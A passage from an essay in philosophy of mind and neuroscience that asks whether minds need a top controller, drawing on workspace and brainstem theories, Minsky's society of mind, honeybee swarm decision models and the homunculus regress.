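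The theory did less well in a large test whose predictions its supporters had agreed to in advance. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, with one burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers could use prefrontal activity to tell a face from an object about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But they found no trace of which face or object it was, and little or no trace of its orientation. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both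 bursts. The rival theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information and places it toward the back of the brain, also failed an important prediction.

These results weaken the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences. They count less against the workspace as an account of access, meaning how information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. Ferrante and colleagues tested where the brain might implement a workspace and considered the computational idea itself hard to test directly. Supporters could locate the workspace elsewhere, or say that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only general categories. All the pictures were also easy to see, so the experiment did not test the contrast between seen and unseen words. Still, the evidence about location is not moving in the theory's favor. *Neural correlates of perceptual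 consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human skull, finds the results broadly consistent with conscious perception depending on sensory areas.

Even if the workspace theory is right about access, conflicts may not have to pass through a workspace. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) observe in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that the basal ganglia can settle competition over action without conscious access, and that the theory's supporters justify broadcasting by the flexibility it brings, not by a need to settle conflicts. The theory therefore does more to explain how specialized systems share information than how conflicts between them are settled.

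### Merker's brainstem proposal

In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, the neuroscientist Merker (2007) places the crucial meeting point lower in the brain. An animal deciding what to do next has to rank its needs, choose a target and choose an action, and the best answer to each depends on the other two. A thirsty deer might do better to drink from a muddy puddle in front of it than from a clear stream behind it, but a different need or starting position could reverse the choice. Merker calls this dependence the "selection triangle" and argues that the brain can choose more efficiently if the three decisions constrain one another in a shared framework.

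He finds the parts for such a framework in the upper brainstem and the structures next to it. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, aligns maps of space from the different senses and helps to select targets. It receives signals about the body's needs from the hypothalamus, and the results of action selection in the basal ganglia through the substantia nigra. The cerebral cortex is one important source among many competing to influence the selection. The framework does more than select, since it also represents where things are and where the body is, but it needs no general knowledge of goals.

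Some of his evidence comes from rats without a cerebral cortex. They still stand, climb, swim, groom and defend themselves, and females that lost their cortex in infancy can grow up to raise young, though with some deficits. So an executive in the cortex isn't what keeps these behaviors coherent in a rat. The experiments provide much less evidence about planning days ahead.

Merker also argues from anatomy. No nerve that moves muscles starts above the midbrain, so the forebrain can affect behavior only through a narrow stretch of the brainstem. But the brainstem needn't control everything that passes through it. Merker himself notes that the motor cortex connects directly to the cells that drive the muscles, so some commands could pass through the brainstem without the brainstem comparing them with anything.

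His larger claim, that these structures are also central to consciousness, is more controversial. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that experiments contradict it, while *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls it a minority view that the evidence doesn't rule out. His proposal about integrating needs, targets and actions could be correct even if consciousness depends on the cortex.

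### Who sets the bids?

If one part of the mind could set every bid, it would be the ruler, and the selector would only carry out its choices. The shared-selector view therefore depends on where the bids' strengths come from. Redgrave and colleagues think that inherited circuits and learning from rewards both shape these strengths, and that information about the current situation can raise or lower them. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition that accounts for human behavior* shows how large the situation's influence could be. In its model, the connections from the cortex to the basal ganglia compute how well each action suits the current situation. The basal ganglia then pick the action with the highest score.

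Some of the influence on the bids does look like the work of an executive. Norman and Shallice's supervisor works by adding activation to particular schemas. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in a passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Baars's and Dehaene's Global Workspace Theory*, say that information becomes conscious when "top-down attentional amplification" mobilizes the cells that represent it. A critic can fairly ask what directs the amplification. If the answer is that attention results from another competition, the critic can ask the same question about the bids in that competition.

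A part of the mind that can change some bids can't necessarily decide every contest. Suppose the planning part of a student's mind can add up to 0.3 to any bid. If studying starts at 0.5 and going to the kitchen at 0.7, the addition raises studying to 0.8 and it wins. If the student hasn't eaten all day and the kitchen starts at 0.9, studying loses even with the full addition. The planner would be a ruler, or topmost center, only if it could always add enough to win. Merker points out that deliberate effort sometimes overcomes an urge and sometimes fails against strong fear, hunger or pain, which suggests that in people there is a limit to how much the planner can add.

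### Whether the selector is itself at the top

The basal ganglia easily meet the first two conditions, since they are one set of structures and they last. They fail the third because many conflicts never reach them. The spinal cord can settle some conflicts over control of a leg, and some kind of selection probably happens throughout the brain. Like the committee's vote count, the basal ganglia meet the fourth condition only if any comparison of strengths counts as a decision. In *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, Bechtel and Huang compare the basal ganglia to a vote, in which assessments from different systems compete to control two pathways, one that lets an action go ahead and one that holds it back.

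The workspace is a worse candidate for a ruler. Baars et al. (2013) call it a "functional hub". The hub may last, but the coalition using it keeps changing. Each specialist takes up only the messages it can use, so they aren't commands. Many processes also bypass the workspace. Baars describes experiments in which people heard "They all rose" and then judged whether "stood" or "flower" was a real word. "Rose" has to be a verb there, so "stood" should have had an advantage, but it had none for the first few hundred milliseconds. This suggests that the process that looks up word meanings runs at first without using the rest of the sentence.

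Merker says the superior colliculus is probably at the "functional top" of control in its own domain, the selection of targets. Monkeys with damage there can still move their eyes to a target, but they make a smaller variety of eye movements and are hard to distract. He compares this to a good army that keeps functioning after losing its commander. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that other parts of the brain can do much of what the colliculus does. Being the top in one domain also doesn't satisfy the condition that any conflict can go to the topmost center.

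### Settling and governing

Settling a contest is different from governing. This is the reply to the objection that whatever settles the mind's conflicts is in charge of the mind, however simple it is. Settling a contest means ending it, so that one side acts and the other doesn't, while governing requires having aims for the whole and being able to impose them, even against the stronger side. An auctioneer settles who gets a painting, but the bidders' money determines the result. Another competent auctioneer would produce the same result, whereas a new ruler with different aims could change the outcome.

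A selector's own settings complicate this a little. The bonus for continuing a behavior lets an animal keep eating when its bid for eating is 0.50 and its bid for drinking is 0.55. Moderate increases in the chemical messenger dopamine also seem to make switching easier, and decreases seem to make it harder. Two animals with identical bids could therefore behave differently because their selectors differ. But these settings apply to whatever behavior is under way, so they don't favor eating itself over drinking.

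The view allows a mind to have executives. Baars thinks the nervous system contains parts that act as executives, and he compares them to a government regulating a market economy. The government has real influence, but most transactions go ahead without it. On this view, an executive can make and propose plans and strengthen some bids, but still lose.

A selector only settles contests between bids, so it chooses well only if the bids are good. If a drinker's bid for another glass is too strong, it will win every time. Learning can correct the bids, but only after the consequences arrive, and it usually takes repeated experience. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may never face the same choice again, so some part of the mind has to imagine the consequences beforehand and turn them into bids. The quality of the choice depends much more on that part than on the selector.

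## The case for control with no top

On the third view, a mind needs no central place at all, not even a shared selector that gives no orders. The mind's parts weaken, help and suppress one another directly, and these interactions determine what the creature does next. People who hold this view accept that minds contain controllers, perhaps a great many, but deny that all lines of control must lead up to a single part. To make their case, they need mechanisms that end conflicts without a central part to settle them, and some reason to think the outcomes will be good.

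### Losing control by quarreling

Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, a conflict can end without any agent ruling on it. The longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals, until one of them takes over. While Builder and Wrecker disagree about the tower, their superior, Play-with-Blocks, loses some of its power to hold down Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If Play-with-Dolls takes over, the child picks up a doll and the height of the tower no longer matters. If neither rival takes over, the weakness spreads up to Play, which may lose control to Eat or Sleep.

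Suppose Play starts at strength 0.8 and Eat at 0.4 (the numbers are invented), and Eat gains 0.1 every ten minutes. If the game goes well and Play stays at 0.8, Eat catches up in forty minutes. If a quarrel inside Play weakens it by 0.1 every ten minutes, Eat catches up in twenty, when both are at 0.6. Minsky thinks people know this from experience, since small distractions are easy to ignore while work is going well but hard to ignore once it runs into trouble.

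Eat would have won eventually in either case, because hunger and tiredness grow until the child eats or sleeps. This is how Minsky's hierarchy can end without a top. Its last three agents, Play, Eat and Sleep, suppress one another, and none can stay in control for long. An agent that loses control can also keep working unseen, so a child lying in bed may still imagine building towers.

Competition in small groups also weakens the argument from counting connections. Direct inhibition among 27 behaviors takes 702 connections, while a central selector takes 54. But if the behaviors compete in threes, their nine superiors compete in threes, and the three agents above those compete with one another, there are 13 contests with 6 connections each. A brain could probably support those 78 connections, plus the links between each group and its superior.

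Minsky grants that his assumption of noncompromise may seem extreme, since good human supervisors settle most quarrels before they escalate. He replies that the smallest agents can't hold enough information to bargain. Larger agencies might, in which case Wrecker could wait for one more block in return for a louder crash. A more serious weakness is that the principle penalizes slow progress whether the cause is conflict or incompetence. A child with a difficult puzzle would lose interest just before solving it, unless something else protected the project.

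The same principle can improve a judgment. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) applies it to psychologist Jean Piaget's experiment in which a child watches someone pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and says whether there is now more. An agent called Tall answers "more" because the water stands higher, while an agent called Thin answers "less" because the column is narrower. Their manager, Appearance, gives no answer when both are active, so the decision passes to a second manager, History. History draws on an agent called Confined, which responds to the fact that nobody added any water. The misleading evidence from Tall and Thin cancels out, and no agent has to judge which kind of evidence is better.

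This works only if the right agents share a manager. Minsky points out that putting Tall and Confined together would make things worse. A child's mind therefore has to learn to group agents well as it develops, and he suggests that it groups those with similar skills.

### Parts that need each other

Minsky uses See and Move, the two agents that each work for the other, as an example of what a strict hierarchy can't do. When See calls on Move to shift the front block and Move calls on See to check the path, See takes on a second job before it has finished counting. It can go back to counting once Move has shifted the block.

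The agent See can return to an unfinished job only if something has kept a record of it. Otherwise, the second question would erase the first. Minsky concludes that such loops need temporary memory, and that with enough of it a few agents can do parts of many jobs at once.

One way to keep the hierarchy is to give Move a private copy of See. But something could block that copy's view too, so it would need its own copy of Move, and the copying would never end. A better repair is to put both agents under a superior that turns them on in the right order. That superior would have to detect when See was stuck and what Move needed, information See and Move already have.

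Mutual control is useful and easy to arrange, but it doesn't prove the third view. In Minsky's own diagrams, See and Move both work for Builder, much as two clerks can send each other requests in an office that has a director. Minsky's example shows that a capable mind needs some heterarchy, but it leaves open whether anything stands above the loop.

### Why direct control would be dangerous

Another of Minsky's arguments does count against a top. He was once trying to concentrate on a problem and getting sleepy. He imagined that a competitor, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it first, and his anger kept him awake for a while. Oddly, the problem had never interested Challenger. In Minsky's terms, Work used a fantasy to arouse Anger, and Anger held off Sleep.

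Minsky asks why Work used such a devious trick instead of simply turning Sleep off. He answers that "Directness is too dangerous." If Work could switch off Sleep, people would wear their bodies out, and if it could switch on Anger, they would fight all the time. A species whose members could turn off hunger or pain at will would soon die out. Minsky infers that evolution must have removed the direct connections, leaving agencies to influence one another indirectly, through such things as imagined rivals, promised rewards and cups of coffee.

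People born unable to feel pain tend to accumulate serious injuries, even though they can learn which things are harmful. A central planner that could switch off pain would face a similar danger whenever it did so, and it would have the strongest incentive to do so when an injury was interfering with its plans.

Minsky's argument has a gap, though, because being unable to turn off hunger is different from being unable to overrule it. A hunger striker feels hungry but refuses food, sometimes until death. The argument rules out a topmost center that controls everything, but a defender can still argue for one that has final control over conduct and no control over the body's signals.

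Even that ruler seems to have limits. Nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath, because the brainstem restarts breathing once the person loses consciousness, if not before. People also fall asleep eventually, whatever they have decided. If evolution protected the most urgent needs in this way, some other part overrules the planner on those needs, and the planner fails the fifth condition for a topmost center. This argument applies to creatures with bodies to keep alive, but a mind without such needs might survive under an unlimited ruler.

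### Command that follows information

In Minsky's society of mind, weak and distracted parts give way, but the part that takes over may not have the needed information. McCulloch's "redundancy of potential command" addresses this by giving authority to whichever part has that information.

He worked with Kilmer and Blum to model how this might work in the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem. *The Anarchic Brain* (2011), a blog essay, summarizes the main idea. An animal must always be in exactly one of several modes, such as sleeping, eating, fighting, hunting or grooming. Kilmer and his colleagues list 15, none of which dominates the others. The reticular formation commits the animal to one mode, and other parts of the brain regulate the behavior.

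Authority can follow information without anyone assigning it. Suppose three modules each give weights to eating and fleeing that add up to 1. Two have detected nothing unusual and slightly favor eating, at 0.55 to 0.45. The third has detected the snap of a twig and gives 0.05 to eating and 0.95 to fleeing. In a simple vote, eating would win by two to one. If the modules average their weights, fleeing wins by about 0.62 to 0.38. The third module determines the outcome because its information is much less ambiguous. A minute later, the smell of food may be the unambiguous signal, and a different module will lead.

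The scheme works only if the weights are accurate, because a module that always signaled certainty would always lead. It may also leave the brain with a top. *The Anarchic Brain* argues that a committee runs the brain, but adds that the reticular formation overrides the cortex. If so, the reticular formation is itself a candidate for the top, with a committee inside it. McCulloch's idea explains how a center could work without a chief, but showing that a system can decide without such a center requires a different example.

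### How bees choose a home

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the old queen and cluster nearby for a few days while a few hundred scouts look for a cavity to live in. The queen takes no part in the choice, and no other bee has enough information to make it alone. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most of the bees never visit a site and most of the others see only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best site.

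A returning scout advertises her site with a waggle dance, which gives the site's location and recruits other scouts to inspect it. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied the stop signal, which works against the dance. To give it, a bee butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One stop signal usually has no visible effect, but the dancer becomes more likely to quit as the signals accumulate.

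To find out which scouts stop which dancers, researchers took two honeybee swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the choice was still open, scouts sent stop signals mostly to dancers advertising the rival site. Dancers received 213 signals from scouts with the other color and 24 from scouts with their own. When there were two boxes, 66% of dancers received at least one stop signal, compared with 26% when there was only one.

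Once a swarm had chosen a site, the scouts began sending stop signals to both kinds of dancer about equally. This ended recruitment and helped bring all the scouts back to the cluster in time for the flight. No bee announced the change to the others. Scouts start piping when a site has gathered enough supporters, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

### Breaking a deadlock

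Seeley and his colleagues wrote equations for this process, and Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyzed them further. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each of two sites, and U the uncommitted share, so that A + B + U = 1. The sites have values a and b, and s is the strength of stop signaling. The shares then change at these rates:

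dA/dt = aU − A/a + aAU − sAB

dB/dt = bU − B/b + bBU − sAB

Each equation has four terms. First, uncommitted scouts discover the site, at a rate that rises with its value. Second, committed scouts lose interest, more slowly if the site is good. Third, committed scouts recruit uncommitted ones, at a rate that depends on the shares of both because the two must meet. Fourth, scouts committed to the other site stop some of this site's dancers, who become uncommitted again.

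Now make the sites equal, with value v. This is the hard case, because nothing about the sites favors either. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the growth of A's lead, D = A − B:

dD/dt = D(vU − 1/v)

The stop signals cancel out because both sides lose the same number of scouts to them. They still matter indirectly, because they keep up the supply of uncommitted scouts. A lead grows only if U is greater than 1/v², which means there are enough uncommitted scouts for the larger side to recruit faster than its members lose interest.

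The threshold follows in two steps. At the point where deadlock is about to break, U = 1/v², so each side has half the remainder, (1 − 1/v²)/2. Putting these shares into either equation and setting the rate of change to zero leaves 1/v = sA². Solving for s gives the critical strength:

s* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

For v = 2 this is 32/9, or about 3.56, and for v = 3 it is 108/64, or about 1.69, so two good sites need less stop signaling to break a tie than two mediocre ones. (The formula applies to values above 1. Below that, U would have to be greater than the whole swarm.) One sentence in the introduction to Pais and colleagues' paper gets this relation backward, but the paper's formula and graph support it, as does Srivastava and Leonard's *Bio-inspired decision-making and control*.

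With v = 2 and s = 2, the swarm settles with about 41% of scouts committed to each site and 19% uncommitted. Any lead shrinks, because the uncommitted share is below the 25% needed for a lead to grow. When s is 5, the even split becomes unstable, and a chance lead of a few bees grows until one site has about 58% of the scouts and the other 17%. If the sites have value 3 (v = 3) and s is still 5, the split is about 81% to 8%.

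A swarm can break a deadlock without reaching a decision, because it decides only when one side reaches a quorum. If the quorum is 70%, the level Pais and colleagues mark in some of their graphs, 58% isn't enough. With v = 2, stop signaling would need a strength of about 14.3 for one side to reach 70%.

It also matters that the signals go to dancers for the other site. Seeley and colleagues compared their model with one in which scouts stop any dancer they meet. In that version the larger side loses more dancers to its own members, which shrinks its lead, and two equal sites always end in deadlock. The same happens in an older model in which scouts convert their rivals directly. In the successful version, no bee needs to know which site is ahead, because she needs to detect only that a dancer is advertising a different site.

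A fixed level of stop signaling makes the swarm choosy. It quickly picks one of two good sites at random, but it stays undecided between two poor ones, which leaves some scouts free to search. In Pais and colleagues' simulations, the swarm then adopts a better third site when one turns up. If nothing better appears and its honey runs low, more stop signaling will force a choice. But too much may make the swarm settle on the worse of two unequal sites.

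### More than two options, and fewer meetings

The two-site model doesn't extend unchanged to three equal sites. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) prove in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that, with Pais and colleagues' settings, no amount of stop signaling breaks a three-way tie. Breaking it would take a negative signaling strength, which would mean scouts encouraging their rivals.

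Reina and colleagues repair the model by letting recruitment and stop signals grow stronger together, relative to scouts' solitary work of discovering and abandoning sites. A high enough ratio of signaling to solitary activity breaks a tie among any number of sites. But the ratio needed rises roughly with the square of the number of sites, so a swarm with many equally good options could easily stay stuck. A high ratio also makes mistakes more likely when one site is better than the rest. The team suggests starting with a low ratio and increasing it over time, which scouts could do individually by becoming more inclined to signal as the days pass.

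Another simplification is that any scout can meet any other, whereas neurons and mental processes have fixed neighbors. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, designed a network in which each member adjusts its opinion to those of the few members it can observe. They proved that when members give enough weight to one another's opinions, the network breaks out of deadlock and makes a unanimous choice. The proof requires that every member can influence every other, directly or through others, so no part of the network can influence all the rest and be immune to influence itself. Some members still have more influence than others, depending on how well connected they are to other well-connected members.

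### Three judges

The bees' agreement doesn't guarantee that they choose well. Bechtel and Huang, in *Philosophy of Neuroscience*, use voting to argue that a system without an executive can be more accurate than its parts. They give a figure of 0.896 for the probability that the majority of three independent judges is right when each is right with probability 0.8. This is the probability that all three are right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384). With five such judges, the majority is right with probability of about 0.942.

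The majority's advantage depends mostly on the judges being independent. If half the time all three judges simply repeat what one of them thinks, the majority is right with probability 0.848. If they always do, the probability falls back to 0.8. The majority can even be less accurate than a single judge. If the judges err only in pairs, and each of the three pairs is wrong together 10% of the time, each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. The majority also does worse than a single judge when each judge is worse than chance.

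The parts of a brain share their senses, their body and their history, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. An optical illusion misleads every process that depends on vision. Some gain from pooling probably survives, since touch and memory can correct the eyes, but 0.896 is an upper figure for a case that brains rarely meet. (With three or more options, majorities can also run in a circle, which is a problem for consistency more than accuracy.)

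### From swarms to executive control

Models of this kind fit simple choices most naturally. Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017), in *Control without Controllers*, extend them to the regulation of thought and behavior, the work usually assigned to an executive. They observe that most research assumes the brain has separate modules for control, which is intuitive because controlling a process seems different from carrying it out. They propose instead that both happen in the same places, across large numbers of simple units, and that control often emerges from rules for how the units interact. They use social insects and other animal groups as models because distributed systems are unfamiliar to people and a few well-understood cases make the idea easier to grasp.

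In Norman and Shallice's model, the driver on his way to his sister's house needs a supervisor to boost the right turn against his habit of turning left toward the office. On a distributed account, the processes that store the plan could inhibit the habit themselves, as scout bees for one box inhibit dancers for the other. If those processes were too weak at the junction, he would drive to the office. Both accounts predict this slip, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

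In *A new era for executive function research*, Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett describe a shift from centralized to distributed accounts of abilities such as working memory and mental flexibility, meant to explain them without an all-powerful executive. In *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025) report cognitive control in rats that lacked the medial prefrontal cortex, which many researchers regard as a controller. This is evidence against one proposed location for an executive in rats, though another region could have provided the control.

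Bechtel and Huang give a reason to expect control with no top in anything that evolved. When a program fails, programmers usually patch the faulty part rather than redesign the whole program. Evolution similarly keeps a new connection between controllers if it helps the animal or at least does little harm. Nothing in this process preserves a pyramid with one controller at the top, so the argument suggests that such a pyramid is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

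Badre complained that those who deny there is an executive offer little positive evidence. The bee models partly answer this complaint. They show exactly how a population with no chief can reach a choice, when it will fail, and how it could be repaired. But they don't show that a brain resists temptation or changes its plans in this way.

### Bees, minds and designers

The argument depends on a similarity of mechanism between swarms and brains, so it doesn't require a swarm to be a mind. If a swarm were a mind, it would refute the claim that every possible mind has a topmost center. Seeley and colleagues compare their swarms with a standard model of choice in primate brains, in which populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one population crosses a threshold. The resemblance extends to some quirks of perception. People need a bigger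 difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones, and in Pais and colleagues' model, swarms need a bigger difference to tell two good sites apart than two poor ones. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* measures such perceptual laws for the colony as a whole, with the quality of a nest site as the stimulus.

Scout bees differ from Builder and Wrecker more importantly in their aims than in their size. Scouts disagree about which site is best, but they share the aim of finding a good one because they all have to live in whichever site the swarm picks. Builder and Wrecker don't disagree about any fact, but their aims conflict. The equations don't require a shared aim, so a and b could be the strengths of two urges, and one urge would still win. But its winning wouldn't be correct in the sense that a choice of nest can be. There is a fact about which cavity will keep the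 colony alive through winter, and it's much less clear that there is a fact about whether the tower should stand. Swarms are therefore better evidence that a system without a top can act as a unit than that it can resolve a conflict of aims wisely.

A swarm can also choose only among the sites its scouts have found. It can't come up with a plan to combine two errands in one trip; a scout would have to bring that plan back already made. And each scout judges a cavity with her own brain, which may have its own center of control.

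The scouts meet in one place, on the surface of the cluster, as a defender of shared selectors can point out, and this makes the swarm more like a brain with a selector than it first appears. But the cluster only gives the scouts a place to meet, and they do the comparing themselves by stopping one another. Gray and colleagues' network can do without a common meeting place.

Others object that the real top may be whatever designed the rules. Evolution gave the bees their stop signal, engineers wrote the network's equations, and Rodney Brooks designed his robots without a central planner. But a topmost center has to be part of the mind, and these designers are outside it. They also don't settle particular conflicts. The rule that scouts stop rival dancers, for example, doesn't favor the pink box over the yellow one.

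The objection is stronger when it concerns rules that change during a choice. If the swarm should signal more as its honey runs low, something has to control that increase, and a part that controlled it for every scout would have real power over when the choice ended. Reina and colleagues' proposal avoids this by having each scout raise her own signaling. Whether brains do anything similar depends on their anatomy. A signal that spread through the whole brain from one source would control how long conflicts last, even if it did not affect which option wins.

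## Whether an executive explains intelligence or assumes it

The bee models show how a group can choose without a leader. Some critics of the executive go further and argue that an executive would explain nothing even if the mind had one, because its own intelligence would still need explaining. This argument is called the homunculus regress, from the Latin for "little man".

### The argument step by step

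In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic argument against the belief that an act is intelligent only if an earlier act of thinking guides it. On that belief, a chess player castles intelligently because she has first considered a rule about protecting the king. But people can also consider rules well or badly, since a player can choose a rule that doesn't suit the position. To consider rules well, she would first have to consider how to consider them, and before that how to do that, and so on without end, so she would never move a piece. Ryle concluded that people can do things intelligently without a separate act of thought beforehand.

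The version that threatens an executive has a controller where Ryle had an act of thinking:

1. People often choose sensibly between conflicting aims.
2. Anything that chooses sensibly does so because a controller inside it makes the choice.
3. The controller makes the choice by using the same abilities that the person showed.
4. So the controller needs a controller inside it, which needs another, and so on without end.

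The argument depends mostly on its third premise, because a controller that lacked the person's abilities wouldn't need a controller of its own. For example, the person who has accepted two dinner invitations for Friday realizes on Monday that they clash. If the executive catches the clash because it understands calendars and dinners, the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain. But if the executive compares two stored dates and sends a signal when they match, the explanation tells us something, because comparing dates requires no understanding of dinners.

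A defender could instead keep the third premise and give up the second, by saying that people need an inner controller but the controller itself doesn't. Minsky asks anyone who says this why we would need minds if a Self inside us could do our wanting and choosing, and why we would need the Self if minds can do these things. He also objects, without relying on the regress, that a Self with no parts offers nothing to build an explanation from. Declaring the Self indivisible therefore stops the regress but leaves the Self unexplained.

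The regress doesn't depend on the controller being at the top. If a mind had a hundred equal members and each of them understood towers, each member's understanding would still need explaining. Views without an executive avoid the regress only if the parts they propose are simple enough not to need that understanding themselves.

### Less clever parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978), and William Lycan developed the answer in *Consciousness* (1987). Both allow little men in an explanation, as long as each is less capable than what it helps explain. A person's ability to plan might come from a dozen parts that each do something narrower, and each of those might consist of still narrower parts. The series ends with parts so simple that a switch could replace them. Buehler (2018), in *The central executive system*, quotes Dennett's condition for success,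 that the executive must break down into "unconscious underlaborers" who need no supervision.

The reply doesn't explain intelligence until someone specifies the parts. A diagram with a box labeled "select relevant information" doesn't specify them, because selecting what is relevant is a large part of intelligence.

### An executive task without an executive

*Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) works through a task called 1-2-AX. Digits and letters appear one at a time, and the participant presses the right button for a target and the left button for anything else. If the last digit was 1, the target is an X that follows an A. If the last digit was 2, the target is a Y that follows a B. Other symbols, such as 3, C and Z, are distractions. The task seems to call for an executive, since the participant has to remember an instruction, ignore distractions, and switch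 when the instruction changes.

But a simple procedure with two memory slots can do it:

1. When a 1 or 2 appears, put it in the first slot, empty the second slot, and press left.
2. When an A or B appears, put it in the second slot in place of whatever is there, and press left.
3. When an X appears, press right if the slots hold 1 and A, and otherwise press left. Then empty the second slot.
4. When a Y appears, press right if the slots hold 2 and B, and otherwise press left. Then empty the second slot.
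5. When anything else appears, leave both slots alone and press left.

Given 1, A, C, X, the procedure stores the 1 and the A, ignores the C, and presses the right button at the X. Given 2, A, X, it presses the left button at the X because the first slot holds a 2. It responds differently to the same pair of letters, as if it understood the instruction, but each step only matches a symbol, changes a slot or presses a button.

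The intelligence could still come from whoever wrote the steps. Hazy and colleagues point out that either a model's designer supplies the knowledge of when to store something, or the model has to learn it. Otherwise, an intelligent homunculus would have to operate the memory. So they built a model that learns when to store information.

In their model, the slots are small groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex, and the basal ganglia act as gates. A group keeps what it is holding until its gate opens and lets something new replace it. A gate opens when its "Go" cells prevail over its "NoGo" cells, by the same release from inhibition that allows an action. Each group has its own gate, so the model can replace an A with a B while keeping the 1.

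The model learns the whole task by trial and error, and at first it stores useful symbols only by chance. When a response earns a reward, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go cells. A disappointing result causes a dip in dopamine, which strengthens the NoGo cells. Storing the 1 helps only later, when the X arrives. But if the model is still holding the 1 when the reward comes, the 1 gradually becomes a predictor of reward, and the dopamine burst shifts earlier, to when the 1 appears. The gate needs to open at that moment, so the burst strengthens the link between the 1 and the Go cells. Storing a C never helps, so the model learns to keep its gates closed to it.

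There is some evidence that people learn in a similar way. Parkinson's disease lowers dopamine, so the model predicts that patients off their medication will learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication will reverse this. Hazy and colleagues report an experiment that found this pattern, though the patients were making simple choices, not doing the 1-2-AX task.

The model is still much narrower than a person. A human participant can start the task after hearing the instructions, whereas the model has to learn the rules from rewards chosen by its designers. The model explains how simple parts could come to control what a mind keeps in memory, but not how people decide what is worth pursuing.

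### Breaking up the central executive

Psychologists have tried something similar with the central executive in Baddeley's theory of working memory. According to *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, the older theories might explain what the executive controls but not how. The paper quotes "Let a hundred idiots flourish!" as a slogan for the remedy.

In *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control*, the psychologist André Vandierendonck replaces the executive with three interacting parts. An executive memory holds the current task, a collection of learned rules links situations to actions, and an engine applies whichever matching rule is strongest. On this account, the man driving to his sister's house turns right as long as his executive memory holds "visit sister", because the rule for turning toward the office doesn't match.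 If that entry fades, the office rule can match again, and it is probably stronger. The engine selects rules in the same way whatever the task, so it adds no little man. Most of the knowledge is in the rules, and a full explanation has to include how people learn them.

Logie (2016), in *Retiring the central executive*, would drop the concept of a central executive altogether. Some of his evidence comes from an experiment in which people repeated strings of digits while following a moving target with a stylus. The experimenters set each task at the hardest level the person could manage when doing it alone. If both tasks drew on a single pool of attention, performance should have fallen sharply when people did them together. But healthy adults, young and old, still performed at about 80 to 85% of their single-task level on both. People with Alzheimer's disease dropped by around 40%. In a later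 study, speeding up the target made tracking worse but left digit recall unaffected. Logie infers that coordinating two tasks may be a specific ability, which Alzheimer's damages and healthy aging spares. He suggests that control arises from many specialized functions interacting, as in an insect colony.

These results are good evidence against a single pool of attention, but a controller doesn't have to be a pool. "Interaction" can also become a placeholder, just as "executive" was, unless someone specifies which parts interact and how. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, a later lecture by Logie, begins to specify this. Someone who remembers words by silently repeating them uses one set of components, and someone who also pictures the words uses additional ones. This doesn't explain what picks the strategy. Logie grants that computer models of self-organizing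 control aren't yet a full alternative, and that treating the executive as a single capacity is useful for comparing people.

Supporters of Baddeley's theory haven't accepted the proposal to retire the executive. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* still calls for a unified executive with limited capacity, but has no framework for one yet. It compares the executive to a national government, which delegates routine business and takes over when something unexpected happens. The analogy describes the job well, but it doesn't explain how unintelligent parts could do it, because a government consists of intelligent people.

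Buehler thinks the critics have exaggerated how much ability the executive is supposed to have. Suppose a woman is adding 123,145 and 224,187 in her head on Hollywood Boulevard. Her executive system keeps the numbers in memory and stops the neon signs from distracting her, but it doesn't do the adding. So the third premise of the regress argument is false for arithmetic.

Psychologists have also tested parts of the executive separately. Akira Miyake and his colleagues distinguished switching between tasks, updating memory, and inhibition. Later work divided inhibition further, finding that suppressing a habitual response was closely related to ignoring a present distraction, but that neither was related to resisting intrusions from information that used to matter. Nobody could have predicted this division from the idea of a little man who does the inhibiting.

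Buehler's defense is less convincing when we need to explain control itself. Keeping numbers in memory is clearly different from adding them, but switching to a more urgent task at the right moment is very close to choosing sensibly. To explain that switching, the executive needs a mechanism like learned gating, or the regress starts again. Buehler's fallback is that finding out how switching and inhibiting combine is still progress, even if they are abilities of the whole person.

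### Whether a controller could learn its job

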